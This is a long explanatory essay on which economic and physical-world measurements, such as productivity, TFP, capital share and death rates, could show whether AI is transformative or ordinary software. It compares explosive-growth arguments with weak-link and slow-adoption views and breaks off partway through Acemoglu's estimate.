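# Physical-world measures that would tell transformative AI from ordinary software

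## What is in dispute and what a measurement could settle

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether today's AI, or the AI of the next few years, is transformative. Some expect it to speed up construction, medicine and output beyond anything on record. Others expect it to spread much as computers did, with large effects that take decades to arrive and leave growth within its familiar range. Both sides can agree on what AI does on a computer, because their disagreement is about its effects in the physical world.

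Each side has striking evidence from late 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Alpöge had worked with the company's Claude models. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The American economy, meanwhile, grew at an ordinary pace. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, put output per hour in the nonfarm business sector 2.4 percent above its level a year earlier, compared with average growth of 2.2 percent a year since 1947.

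### Capability, use and effect

These two facts are compatible because what AI can do, how widely people use it, and what changes as a result are separate questions. The proof bears on the first. Arguments about AI often confuse these questions, as when a critic cites flat productivity to dispute a claim about ability, or an enthusiast treats a benchmark score as a forecast of growth.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 with separate parameters for the share of work within AI's reach, the share of that work people actually do with AI, and the resulting gain in productivity. For mid-2026, it sets the first at 14 percent and the second at 10 percent, which means people use AI for 1.4 percent of all work. If AI makes that work about 35 percent more productive, the low end of the paper's range, national output is at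 most half a percent higher, and that gain has built up over several years.

An effect of that size is hard to see in the official figures. The bureau's first estimate of productivity growth over the year to the third quarter, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 percentage points lower than the revised estimate.

The 14 percent figure is an imperfect measure of AI's ability because it is based on use, specifically records of the work tasks for which people used Claude in late 2025, with assistive use counting half. It therefore lags behind what the newest models can do. Direct tests of ability have a different problem, because models can come close to the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, which leaves that test almost no room to register further progress.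 Use is easier to survey. Korinek and colleagues draw on Census Bureau data showing that 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, but even that figure overstates how much AI is used, since firms that adopt it apply it to few of their tasks.

The economist Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited, according to a summary of his work by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. Much of the dispute is about how much these limits would slow innovation and whether AI could ease them.

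### Definitions of transformative AI

Some definitions of transformative AI are about ability alone. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) applies the term to AI that lets unaided machines "perform every economically valuable task better than humans" and so, "if implemented", automate all human labor. Agrawal and colleagues borrow the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and take it to mean millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in nearly every field of thought, each working 10 to 100 times as fast. AI could meet either description without changing the economy. Economists are arguing about implementation, which neither description requires.

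Defining transformative AI by its effects ties the term to events that statistics can record. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, uses this section's opening comparison with the Industrial Revolution and follows twelve economic indicators to see whether such a change has begun. People can still disagree about how much change would equal an Industrial Revolution.

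A growth threshold removes that vagueness. Explosive growth means that output grows far faster than it has historically, and economists often set the threshold at 30 percent a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in under three years. But a sharp threshold can exclude cases most people would want to include. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues model, the US economy is growing by 15.4 percent a year in 2030, only about half the threshold, yet they describe the consequences as going well beyond any event in history. Growth is also a narrow measure. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal list it as one of nine "Grand Challenges", alongside income distribution, decision-making power and human well-being.

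Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, prefer to define transformative AI by degrees. They compared four earlier definitions and found them too loose for forecasting. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying what would count as radical. In their scheme, transformative AI brings irreversible change on the scale of a single invention such as electricity or nuclear power, while *radically* transformative AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. They grade a change by how much of society it affects, how basic the affected parts of life are, and how large and sudden it is. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed relations between great powers suddenly and fundamentally, but affected far less of life than steam power did.

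Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "radically transformative" for roughly what the Stanford lab calls "transformative". AI that did for this century what electricity did for the last would therefore be transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense but not in the Stanford lab's, even if everyone agreed on the facts. The Stanford sense is more demanding and more useful for a test, because ordinary growth over a long enough period would count against the claim that AI is transformative.

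### General-purpose technologies and ordinary software

A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, that most of the economy uses, and that prompts further inventions. Standard examples are electricity, steam power and computing. Showing that AI is a general-purpose technology would not settle the dispute, since both sides can agree that it is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that steam power helped to start the Industrial Revolution, but that general-purpose technologies do not always lead to change on that scale.

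The alternative to transformative AI is "ordinary software", meaning AI whose effects resemble those of earlier computing. It could earn a great deal of money, change many office jobs and spread to every industry, but growth, construction and death rates would stay within the range that earlier technologies produced and change at about the same speed as before. The best-known version of this view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology".

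In the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy grows by 2.4 percent in 2030, compared with 2.0 percent without AI. Their middle scenario is harder to classify as either transformative AI or ordinary software. Growth reaches 5.4 percent, which is above the US rate of 4.7 percent in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom, but far below explosive growth. Anyone designing a test with only two outcomes has to decide in advance how to classify such a result.

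### The quantities to be measured

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers become more skilled or better organized, and also when their employer simply buys them more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined, so it leaves out the contribution of the extra machines. In the usual calculation:

growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital share × growth of capital) − (labor share × growth of hours)

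The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. Suppose it is 40 percent, and that in one year output grows by 5 percent, the stock of capital grows by 8 percent, and hours worked do not change. Labor productivity has then risen by 5 percent, while TFP has risen by 5 − (0.4 × 8) = 1.8 percent.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can raise output. It can add to capital, which lets the economy produce more with existing methods, or it can improve the methods themselves. Heavy spending on data centers could raise labor productivity through capital alone and leave total factor productivity (TFP) nearly flat. Capital's share of income also matters, because it should rise if machines take over work that people did. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, that share rises from 40 to 55 percent by 2030.

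Input measures record the resources that go into AI, such as data-center spending or power. Outcome measures record what people get from it, such as output per hour, approved medicines or lower death rates. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats AI investment, firms' use of AI and data-center electricity as preconditions for a deeper change, and rightly does not infer growth from them. Some physical measures, such as the electricity a data center draws, are still input measures.

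However, physical outcomes have an advantage over GDP. Agrawal and colleagues report Diane Coyle and John Poquiz's argument that GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalized services. Flat GDP might therefore mean that AI has done little, or that GDP leaves out what it has done. Counting deaths or finished homes doesn't require putting a price on those goods and services.

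Timing complicates all of these measures. The adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a country. The impact lag is the time from its first commercial use to a visible change in a statistic, and it varies by statistic. A chemist might start using an AI model within weeks of its release, but a medicine the chemist designs with it must still be tested in trials, approved and prescribed before it can lower a death rate.

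### How much an observation tells

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one view over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first view divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying someone's earlier odds for the first view by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterward. The example below starts from even odds between transformative AI and ordinary software, and its probabilities are illustrative.

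| Observation by a fixed date | Probability if AI is transformative | Probability if AI is ordinary software | Likelihood ratio | Chance of "transformative" afterward, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center construction booms | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Output per hour grows more than 8% a year for two years | 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% |
| Output per hour does not do so | 70% | 99% | 0.7 | 41% |

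The data center boom is very weak evidence about whether AI is transformative or ordinary software. Companies build data centers because they expect profits, and they would build them whether or not they turned out to be right. Chip sales and power demand would add little evidence, since the same construction drives them too.

Two years of 8 percent growth would be close to decisive, because only the transformative view gives it a serious chance. The absence of such growth would be much weaker evidence, since in the example even that view gave it only a 30 percent chance by that date, perhaps because its supporters allowed for a long impact lag. If the growth still hasn't appeared at later dates, the evidence against the transformative view becomes stronger, because a lag becomes a less plausible explanation.

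Measurements from 2026 do little yet to distinguish between the main views. Korinek and colleagues start their three scenarios from the same mid-2026 figures, and almost all the divergence comes after 2027. They conclude that none can be ruled out today. The Stanford lab, in its July 1, 2026 update, likewise saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

Individual entries in the Stanford tracker need careful interpretation for the same reason. The lab simulates how each indicator would have behaved had it stayed near its 2010 trend level, and labels a reading in the top 5 percent of that range "strong evidence". It gives the capital share this label, although it notes that the share is continuing a historical upward trend. A share that keeps rising as it did before modern AI is about as probable if AI is ordinary software as if it is transformative, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

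None of this arithmetic works if each side chooses its probabilities after seeing the result. Pre-registration, or publishing the measure, threshold, date and scoring rule before the data exist, prevents that. A recent dispute in mathematics shows why this matters. The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes AI as superhuman at solving open problems and counts dozens solved within a few months. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, object that announced successes are "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody knows how many problems AI tried and failed to solve. They fixed a list of 68 open problems in advance, gave five AI models the same budget of $300 a problem, and reported every result. The best model solved 3 percent and the others none. This result doesn't invalidate the announced proofs, but it provides a success rate, which the announcements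 alone cannot.

The two sides may also disagree about which direction of change in an economic measure counts as evidence. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a rising ratio of capital to output as a sign of an approaching "economic singularity", a point after which growth accelerates rapidly. The Stanford lab dropped that indicator because the ratio might rise early in a transformation, as machines accumulate, and fall later, as each machine produces more.

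A registered test must also name the data vintage, meaning which release of a statistic it will use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated annualized productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6 percent, then revised it to 4.9 percent. A bet that growth would exceed 4 percent would have lost under the first release but won under the second.

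## The view that AI will break long-run growth trends

An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but not to make more workers. People who expect AI to cause explosive growth think this limit has kept growth in output per person near 2 percent a year in rich countries, and that AI able to do human work would remove the limit.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out the economic argument and weighs nine objections to it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models behind that argument. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, expects the process to begin within about a decade, as does the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil and Besiroglu give no timing more specific than this century.

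### Why labor limits growth

A standard formula for output is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, A is TFP and a is the capital share. If the capital share is 0.4, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 32 percent, because 2^0.4 is 1.32. Each worker has more equipment, but each extra piece adds less than the one before.

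Saving therefore can't sustain growth by itself. Suppose a country invests 25 percent of its output, and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. Once its capital is worth five years of output, all the investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops. To keep growing, the country needs better methods, which raise A. If capital then keeps pace with output and hours stay constant, output growth equals TFP growth divided by the labor share. With a labor share of 0.6, TFP growth of 1.2 percent a year gives output growth of 1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2 percent a year.

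### Machines that replace workers

If machines can do everything that workers do, investment increases L as well as K. Doubling the machines then doubles output too. In symbols, K takes the place of L and the formula collapses to Y = A × K. Diminishing returns disappear, and the growth rate, as Trammell and Korinek show, becomes

growth = (saving rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

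Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion, and US output was $29 trillion in 2024, so a dollar of capital produces roughly 40 cents a year. With the saving and depreciation rates above, growth would be (0.25 × 0.4) − 0.05 = 5 percent a year, without any new technology. That is more than double the usual rate, but the economy would still take 14 years to double. At 19 percent it would double in four years, and at 30 percent in about 2.6. To reach 30 percent with the same saving rate, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year.

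Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could break long-run growth trends because a digital worker might cost very little compared with what it produces. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 chip prices, software as efficient as the brain would need about $15,000 of computing hardware to do one worker's job. In their model, which assumes no new technology, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the economy saves at least 20 percent of its output, a normal rate for a Western country. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* assumes computing is about five times as expensive and finds that the economy would have to invest about 45 percent of output in computing hardware.

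The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If a digital worker needs ten times as much computing, then under Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the economy would have to save everything it produces. They reply that the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies, although an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000.

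They also concede that adding AI workers might be like adding people, which raises total output without making each person richer. They expect explosive growth to be much harder to achieve if AI does not also speed up research.

### Research that feeds back into growth

Research raises total factor productivity (TFP, or A), but new ideas become harder to find as knowledge advances. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that research effort growing by 1 percent a year produces TFP growth of about 0.32 percent a year in the long run. Research effort can't grow much faster than the population for long while people do the research, but it can grow as fast as output if machines do it.

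Suppose that capital and research effort both grow by 10 percent a year. TFP then grows by 3.2 percent, and output by 10 + 3.2 = 13.2 percent. The economy can now expand capital and research by 13.2 percent, which makes output grow faster still. Economists call this hyperbolic growth: the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. In general it occurs if

returns to research + returns to capital > 1

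With returns to research of 0.32, growth would accelerate if the returns to capital exceeded only 0.68, meaning that doubling all the machines raised output by just over 60 percent. Taken literally, the equation makes output infinite at a finite date, so something must eventually stop the acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this but argue that the limit is far away.

The feedback is much weaker if AI automates research but people still do the rest of the work. Trammell and Korinek calculate that with population growth of 1 percent a year, automating research alone would raise long-run technological growth from about 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. Growth could still surge temporarily by a large amount. In a 2025 revision of their paper, they estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That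 would roughly match the number of human researchers in the world, and the computing capacity has been doubling every ten months. Returns to research also look far higher in chips and software than in the economy as a whole, so automating research alone could be enough to make growth explosive. But progress might depend on experiments that must be done in sequence, or on data that only real economic activity generates.

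If discoveries surged while economic growth stayed ordinary, it would therefore be hard to tell whether explosive growth was beginning or whether automated research could do no more while factories and building sites still depended on people.

Partial automation leaves weak links, which are hard-to-automate tasks that limit total output however fast the other tasks improve. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, AI makes 90 percent of tasks almost free, people do the remaining 10 percent, and output still rises a hundredfold. With 25 percent of tasks left to people and weak links that limit output more strongly, it rises eightfold. Whether such a rise counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold rise averages more than 30 percent a year over 17 years, but only 6 percent over 80. The examples assume almost unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, but Erdil and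 Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

### Why adoption might be faster this time

In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Cotra traced the dispute to two readings of history. Skeptics look at the last 150 years, when growth stayed near 2 percent a year despite the arrival of electricity, radio and computers. Believers look at the last 10,000 years, in which growth rose from perhaps 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC to today's rate. Skeptics think that detailed stories of rapid change always leave out some of the obstacles. Believers think the obstacles skeptics name might rule out growth of 1,000 percent a year, but see no reason they would cap it at 2 or even 10 percent.

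Erdil and Besiroglu agree that most inventions, even cheap fusion power, would not speed up growth. They make an exception for AI because no earlier invention allowed investment to increase the supply of labor. A company can train one AI system and run many copies of it, whereas every human worker needs years of upbringing and education. AI could also help plan and build new capital. Without that help, China grew about 10 percent a year during its industrial catch-up and about 15 percent in its best years. Explosive growth would need only twice that peak rate. But China was adopting methods that richer countries had already developed, so its experience is weaker evidence about growth at the technological frontier.

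The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The reply argues that they studied the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may spend years buying and approving a prediction tool, but its doctors can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Because people can deal with AI much as they would with an assistant, it fits into existing jobs with little reorganization.

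These figures show a short adoption lag, but they don't measure effects on patients or output. Narayanan and Kapoor had also pointed out that although 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of AI's importance, since one short exchange can shape a major decision.

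The two camps also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limits how quickly developers can test on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It attributes the delay to AI needing far more data than people do, and says this may not always be the case.

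The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to be the most important early adopters. AI companies face little regulation and know the tools best, and the systems they build could later help officials reduce bureaucracy for everyone else. The group admits that industry faces more barriers, since companies may have to build robots and refit factories, but it expects AI to help overcome them. For construction or energy, this expectation has the least evidence of any part of the argument, since nearly all the examples of rapid adoption involve people working at computers.

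### The obstacles and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of nine obstacles is to prevent explosive growth, assuming that AI can do nearly all human work.

| Obstacle | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% | Rules would have to hold almost worldwide for decades; Britain's curbs on exporting machinery, in force until the 1840s, failed |
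| Scarce land, energy or other inputs | 10–33% | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold, and built-up land more than sixtyfold |
| Slow automation of hard tasks, such as physical work | 10–33% | The last tasks to be automated add the most, so growth would come late but fast |
| AI that people cannot trust to act as intended | 10–33% | Supervision would have to keep a large share of tasks, perhaps 25%, in human hands |
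| Statistics that miss the growth | 10–33% | Free digital content added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014 |
| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers could raise output without new ideas |
| A preference for human services | 1–10% | It probably covers only 5–10% of tasks |
| The record of earlier technologies | 1–10% | None let investment increase the supply of labor |
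| Physical limits | 1–10% | They are too distant to matter this century |

If the nine obstacles were independent, and each of the first five had a 20 percent chance of blocking explosive growth and each of the last four a 5 percent chance, the probability that none would block it would be only 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is higher, "about as likely as not", which they define as 33 to 66 percent. They argue that the obstacles tend to be overcome together or not at all, because AI capable of overcoming one would probably overcome others. This is plausible for engineering problems but less convincing for regulation, since more powerful AI might frighten governments into stricter rules.

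Most economists expect much slower growth, even if AI advances quickly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to imagine that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year, which would double output in 20 years.

### What should change, and when

Cotra expects that in the early 2030s AI will outperform the best human experts at any job people can do remotely. Such AI could direct human workers to build robots, and within a year or two machines might do all the work of making more AI, from gathering raw materials to running chip factories. She sees a good chance that by 2050 the world will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that she placed third among forecasters predicting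 AI's progress during 2025, though those forecasts concerned what AI can do, not how quickly industry responds.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects an earlier start. In a July interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future the group recommends, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with this delay, economic growth in the scenario reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, doubling output in under 14 months. The group gives such an agreement only a 5 to 20 percent chance, so the growth rate is not a forecast, but it shows how fast the group thinks even a restrained economy could grow.

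| Measure | Expected change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside AI companies | AI does and checks nearly all the research | Kokotajlo's median is the end of 2028 |
| Laboratory output | A surge, except where experiments must follow one another | Soon after AI automates research |
| Chips, factories, power and robots | Materials and machines set the pace of expansion, and the supply of workers no longer does | Early to mid-2030s for Cotra |
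| Output and productivity | Growth above 30% a year | By 2032–33 in *AI 2040*; for Erdil and Besiroglu, about even odds this century if AI can do nearly all work |
| Division of income | Labor's share falls toward zero, and interest rates probably rise | As machines take over production |
| Employment | Only 8% of Americans have paid work | 2036–37 in *AI 2040* |
| Death rates | A faster fall than in the past | Last, given the long impact lag of new medicines |

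The entries for laboratory output and death rates are inferences from the argument, not published forecasts. Wages are missing because the theory does not predict whether they would rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek point out that workers would receive a shrinking share of a rapidly growing total income.

### Signs inside AI companies

Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be safer to automate those last. If so, the decisive change could begin without showing up in any public statistic. Trammell and Korinek checked Nordhaus's proposed signs of approaching rapid growth and found that none had appeared by 2025. But they warn that if AI research is automated first, the theory predicts "minimal advance warning in conventional economic indicators". The ordinary growth figures we observe would then be about as likely whether or not transformative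 AI was approaching.

Cotra therefore wants evidence from inside the companies. She would track the share of changes to a company's software that AI both wrote and reviewed, because if people must approve every step, the work can't go much faster than they do. She also wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they release a product. In *AI 2027*, the leading company sells systems only slightly better than its rivals' and keeps its strongest ones for itself.

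For the physical world, Cotra suggests measuring how much faster a factory makes solar panels after it adopts AI, and then doing the same throughout the chip supply chain. She favors randomized trials, in which some workers use AI and others do not. A 2025 METR trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers. A later trial suggested that AI sped programmers up, though Mogensen and Stockton caution that problems with its method limit confidence in the result.

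Factory output would distinguish the two camps' predictions better than software would. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly could accept that it writes and reviews all of a company's code and still predict little change in construction or manufacturing. But factory evidence would probably come later, and Cotra acknowledges that it is hard to find signs that are both early enough to act on and realistic enough to convince skeptics. AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep their internal figures private. They could report to an outside body that publishes only industry totals, but Cotra doubts this would hide much, because there are so few leading companies that people could guess each one's figures.

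## The views that AI will spread slowly or change little

People who doubt that AI will soon cause explosive growth disagree about how much it will matter. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to remake most work, but over decades. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects it to raise American output by only 1 to 1.5 percent over ten years, an effect close to that of ordinary software. Both views predict unremarkable growth for the rest of the 2020s, but different evidence would count against each, because only Acemoglu's forecast depends heavily on what AI can do.

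### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the obstacles that slow it.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
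| Innovation, or turning methods into products | A code editor with built-in AI | Trials of how much the product helps its users | Products must work reliably |
| Adoption by individuals and firms | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation of organizations and laws | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Firms must reorganize, and rules must change |

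Innovation takes time because a model that can usually do something still has to be made into a product. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of a food-delivery app that works only 80 percent of the time. In December 2024 they thought companies might need a decade or more to build products that made full use of the AI then available. Software has probably moved faster. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan criticized the company for withholding the code, but accepted that agents can now work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

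Narayanan and Kapoor judge AI's spread by how much people use it and for what, since a company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. They report in a 2025 post in AI as Normal Technology that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. They are also cautious about surveys of doctors, which the AI Futures Project takes as a sign of rapid adoption. In an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, most doctors used AI, often for chores such as transcribing notes, but only about 12 percent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up one percentage point in a year. The share of doctors who use AI for any purpose is therefore a poor measure of how much it affects patients.

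Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it requires many people to agree. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and routines before electricity raised output much. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the harm from not modernizing is obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the other steps slow. In law and scientific research, rivals may use AI mainly to outdo one another, producing more documents without much benefit to anyone else.

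The stages also feed back into one another. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires people to use it in real settings. Developers have to expand that use cautiously where mistakes could kill someone. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even AI that improves its own design would face obstacles outside the laboratory, such as existing laws and the need to complete safety trials.

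AI could spread slowly and still have a large, unfamiliar effect. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's impact may be gradual, but disputes that this would make AI similar to earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the eventual change could be enormous. They expect most future work to be specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control, and compare this shift to how the Industrial Revolution redefined work.

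### How weak links limit growth

Even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow, the tasks it could not do would still limit output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a model of the whole economy. (Charles Jones is a different economist from Ben Jones.)

Suppose that producing anything takes two equally important tasks, design and building, and that plentiful designs are a poor substitute for building. A simple formula for output is

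Y = (0.5/x1 + 0.5/x2)^(−1)

where x1 is the amount of design work and x2 the amount of building. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. AI then multiplies the amount of design, while building stays the same.

| Design work (x1) | Output (Y) | Share of spending that goes to design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% |

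Making design free only doubles output. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement, and all further improvement from AI adds just 10 percent more. Design also becomes so cheap that it accounts for almost none of the economy. Jones thinks something similar happened with computing. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but "you and I are not 100 million times more productive" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

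The general version of the formula uses the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI makes a group of tasks free, those tasks previously took a share s of all spending, and nothing else changes, then

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In the design example, s and σ are both 0.5, so the formula gives 2. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2 percent of the US economy, and to all thinking work that people could do remotely, which they estimate at a third of the economy. Their preferred value of σ is 0.3.

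| σ | Gain from free software | Gain from free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | Unlimited | Unlimited |

These gains assume that workers can't change jobs. If all the designers became builders and were equally good at it, x2 would double and output would quadruple. If workers can also move in the case of free cognitive work, the 19 percent gain becomes about 78 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold rise in output, from an economy in which people do only a tenth of the tasks, fits a calculation in which workers change jobs. With σ at 0.5, making 90 percent of tasks free multiplies output by ten, and moving everyone to the remaining tenth multiplies it by ten again. Part of the gap between these economists' estimates therefore comes from their assumptions about how easily workers can move from cognitive to physical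 jobs.

### When the limit disappears

The limit on output disappears if machines take over every task, or if σ is 1 or more, because people can then get by with less of the scarce task. But if people must always do even 5 percent of tasks and σ is 0.3, unlimited automation of the other 95 percent multiplies output by only about 3.6. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

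Their examples of tasks that people may keep for at least several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Law and politics can also keep people doing tasks that machines could already do. The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* notes that London still employs well-paid Underground drivers decades after engineers learned how to replace them wholly or partly. The essay also judged another tenfold increase in the computing used to train AI impractical, but developers have since exceeded that. Its argument about physical work and regulation has held up better. It says these obstacles are strongest in housing, energy, transportation and health care, which it calculates make up over a third of US output.

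Jones and Tonetti also let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. They simulate two rates of improvement in machines. If machines improve as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than on the present trend. If every industry improves as fast as computing has, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

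In the slower simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep 3 percent of them. Ordinary growth until the 2090s would therefore not show whether explosive growth was impossible or only late.

The model's historical results support the emphasis on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their later TFP growth, even with better machines for the tasks already automated. However, nobody has good records of which tasks were automated and when, so the researchers asked ChatGPT to estimate this history. They find that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but halving ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation cuts that gap to 0.1 points a year. The growth forecasts depend on these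 data, though the argument about free software does not.

People who expect explosive growth reply that advanced AI would automate the weak links too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario in the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper it discusses. The prediction is higher mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

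The reply is correct about the mathematics, and Jones would accept it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) says that faster growth requires automating the "vast majority" of weak links, which delays the large gains but does not rule them out. But the reply doesn't show that AI will automate those tasks soon. An AI that outperforms every human scientist would still need capable robots, and permission to use them, to rewire a house. The case for early explosive growth depends on AI also shortening the time it takes to get both, and AI's progress in mathematics is only indirect evidence that it can.

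### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) reaches a much smaller number with a simpler method, a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the cost saving multiplied by that part's weight in the economy. If firms save 10 percent on something that makes up 5 percent of costs, total productivity rises by 0.5 percent.

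The calculation, which Acemoglu first published in 2024, begins with the tasks that AI could affect, about 20 percent of the total when weighted by wages. Acemoglu assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of these within ten years:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6 percent of all tasks

AI cuts the labor cost of these tasks by an assumed 27 percent. That is the average of the gains in two experiments, 14 percent for customer-support agents and 40 percent for professional writers. Labor makes up about 54 percent of the cost of the work, so

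0.046 × 0.27 × 0.54 = 0.0067, or about 0.7 percent over ten years

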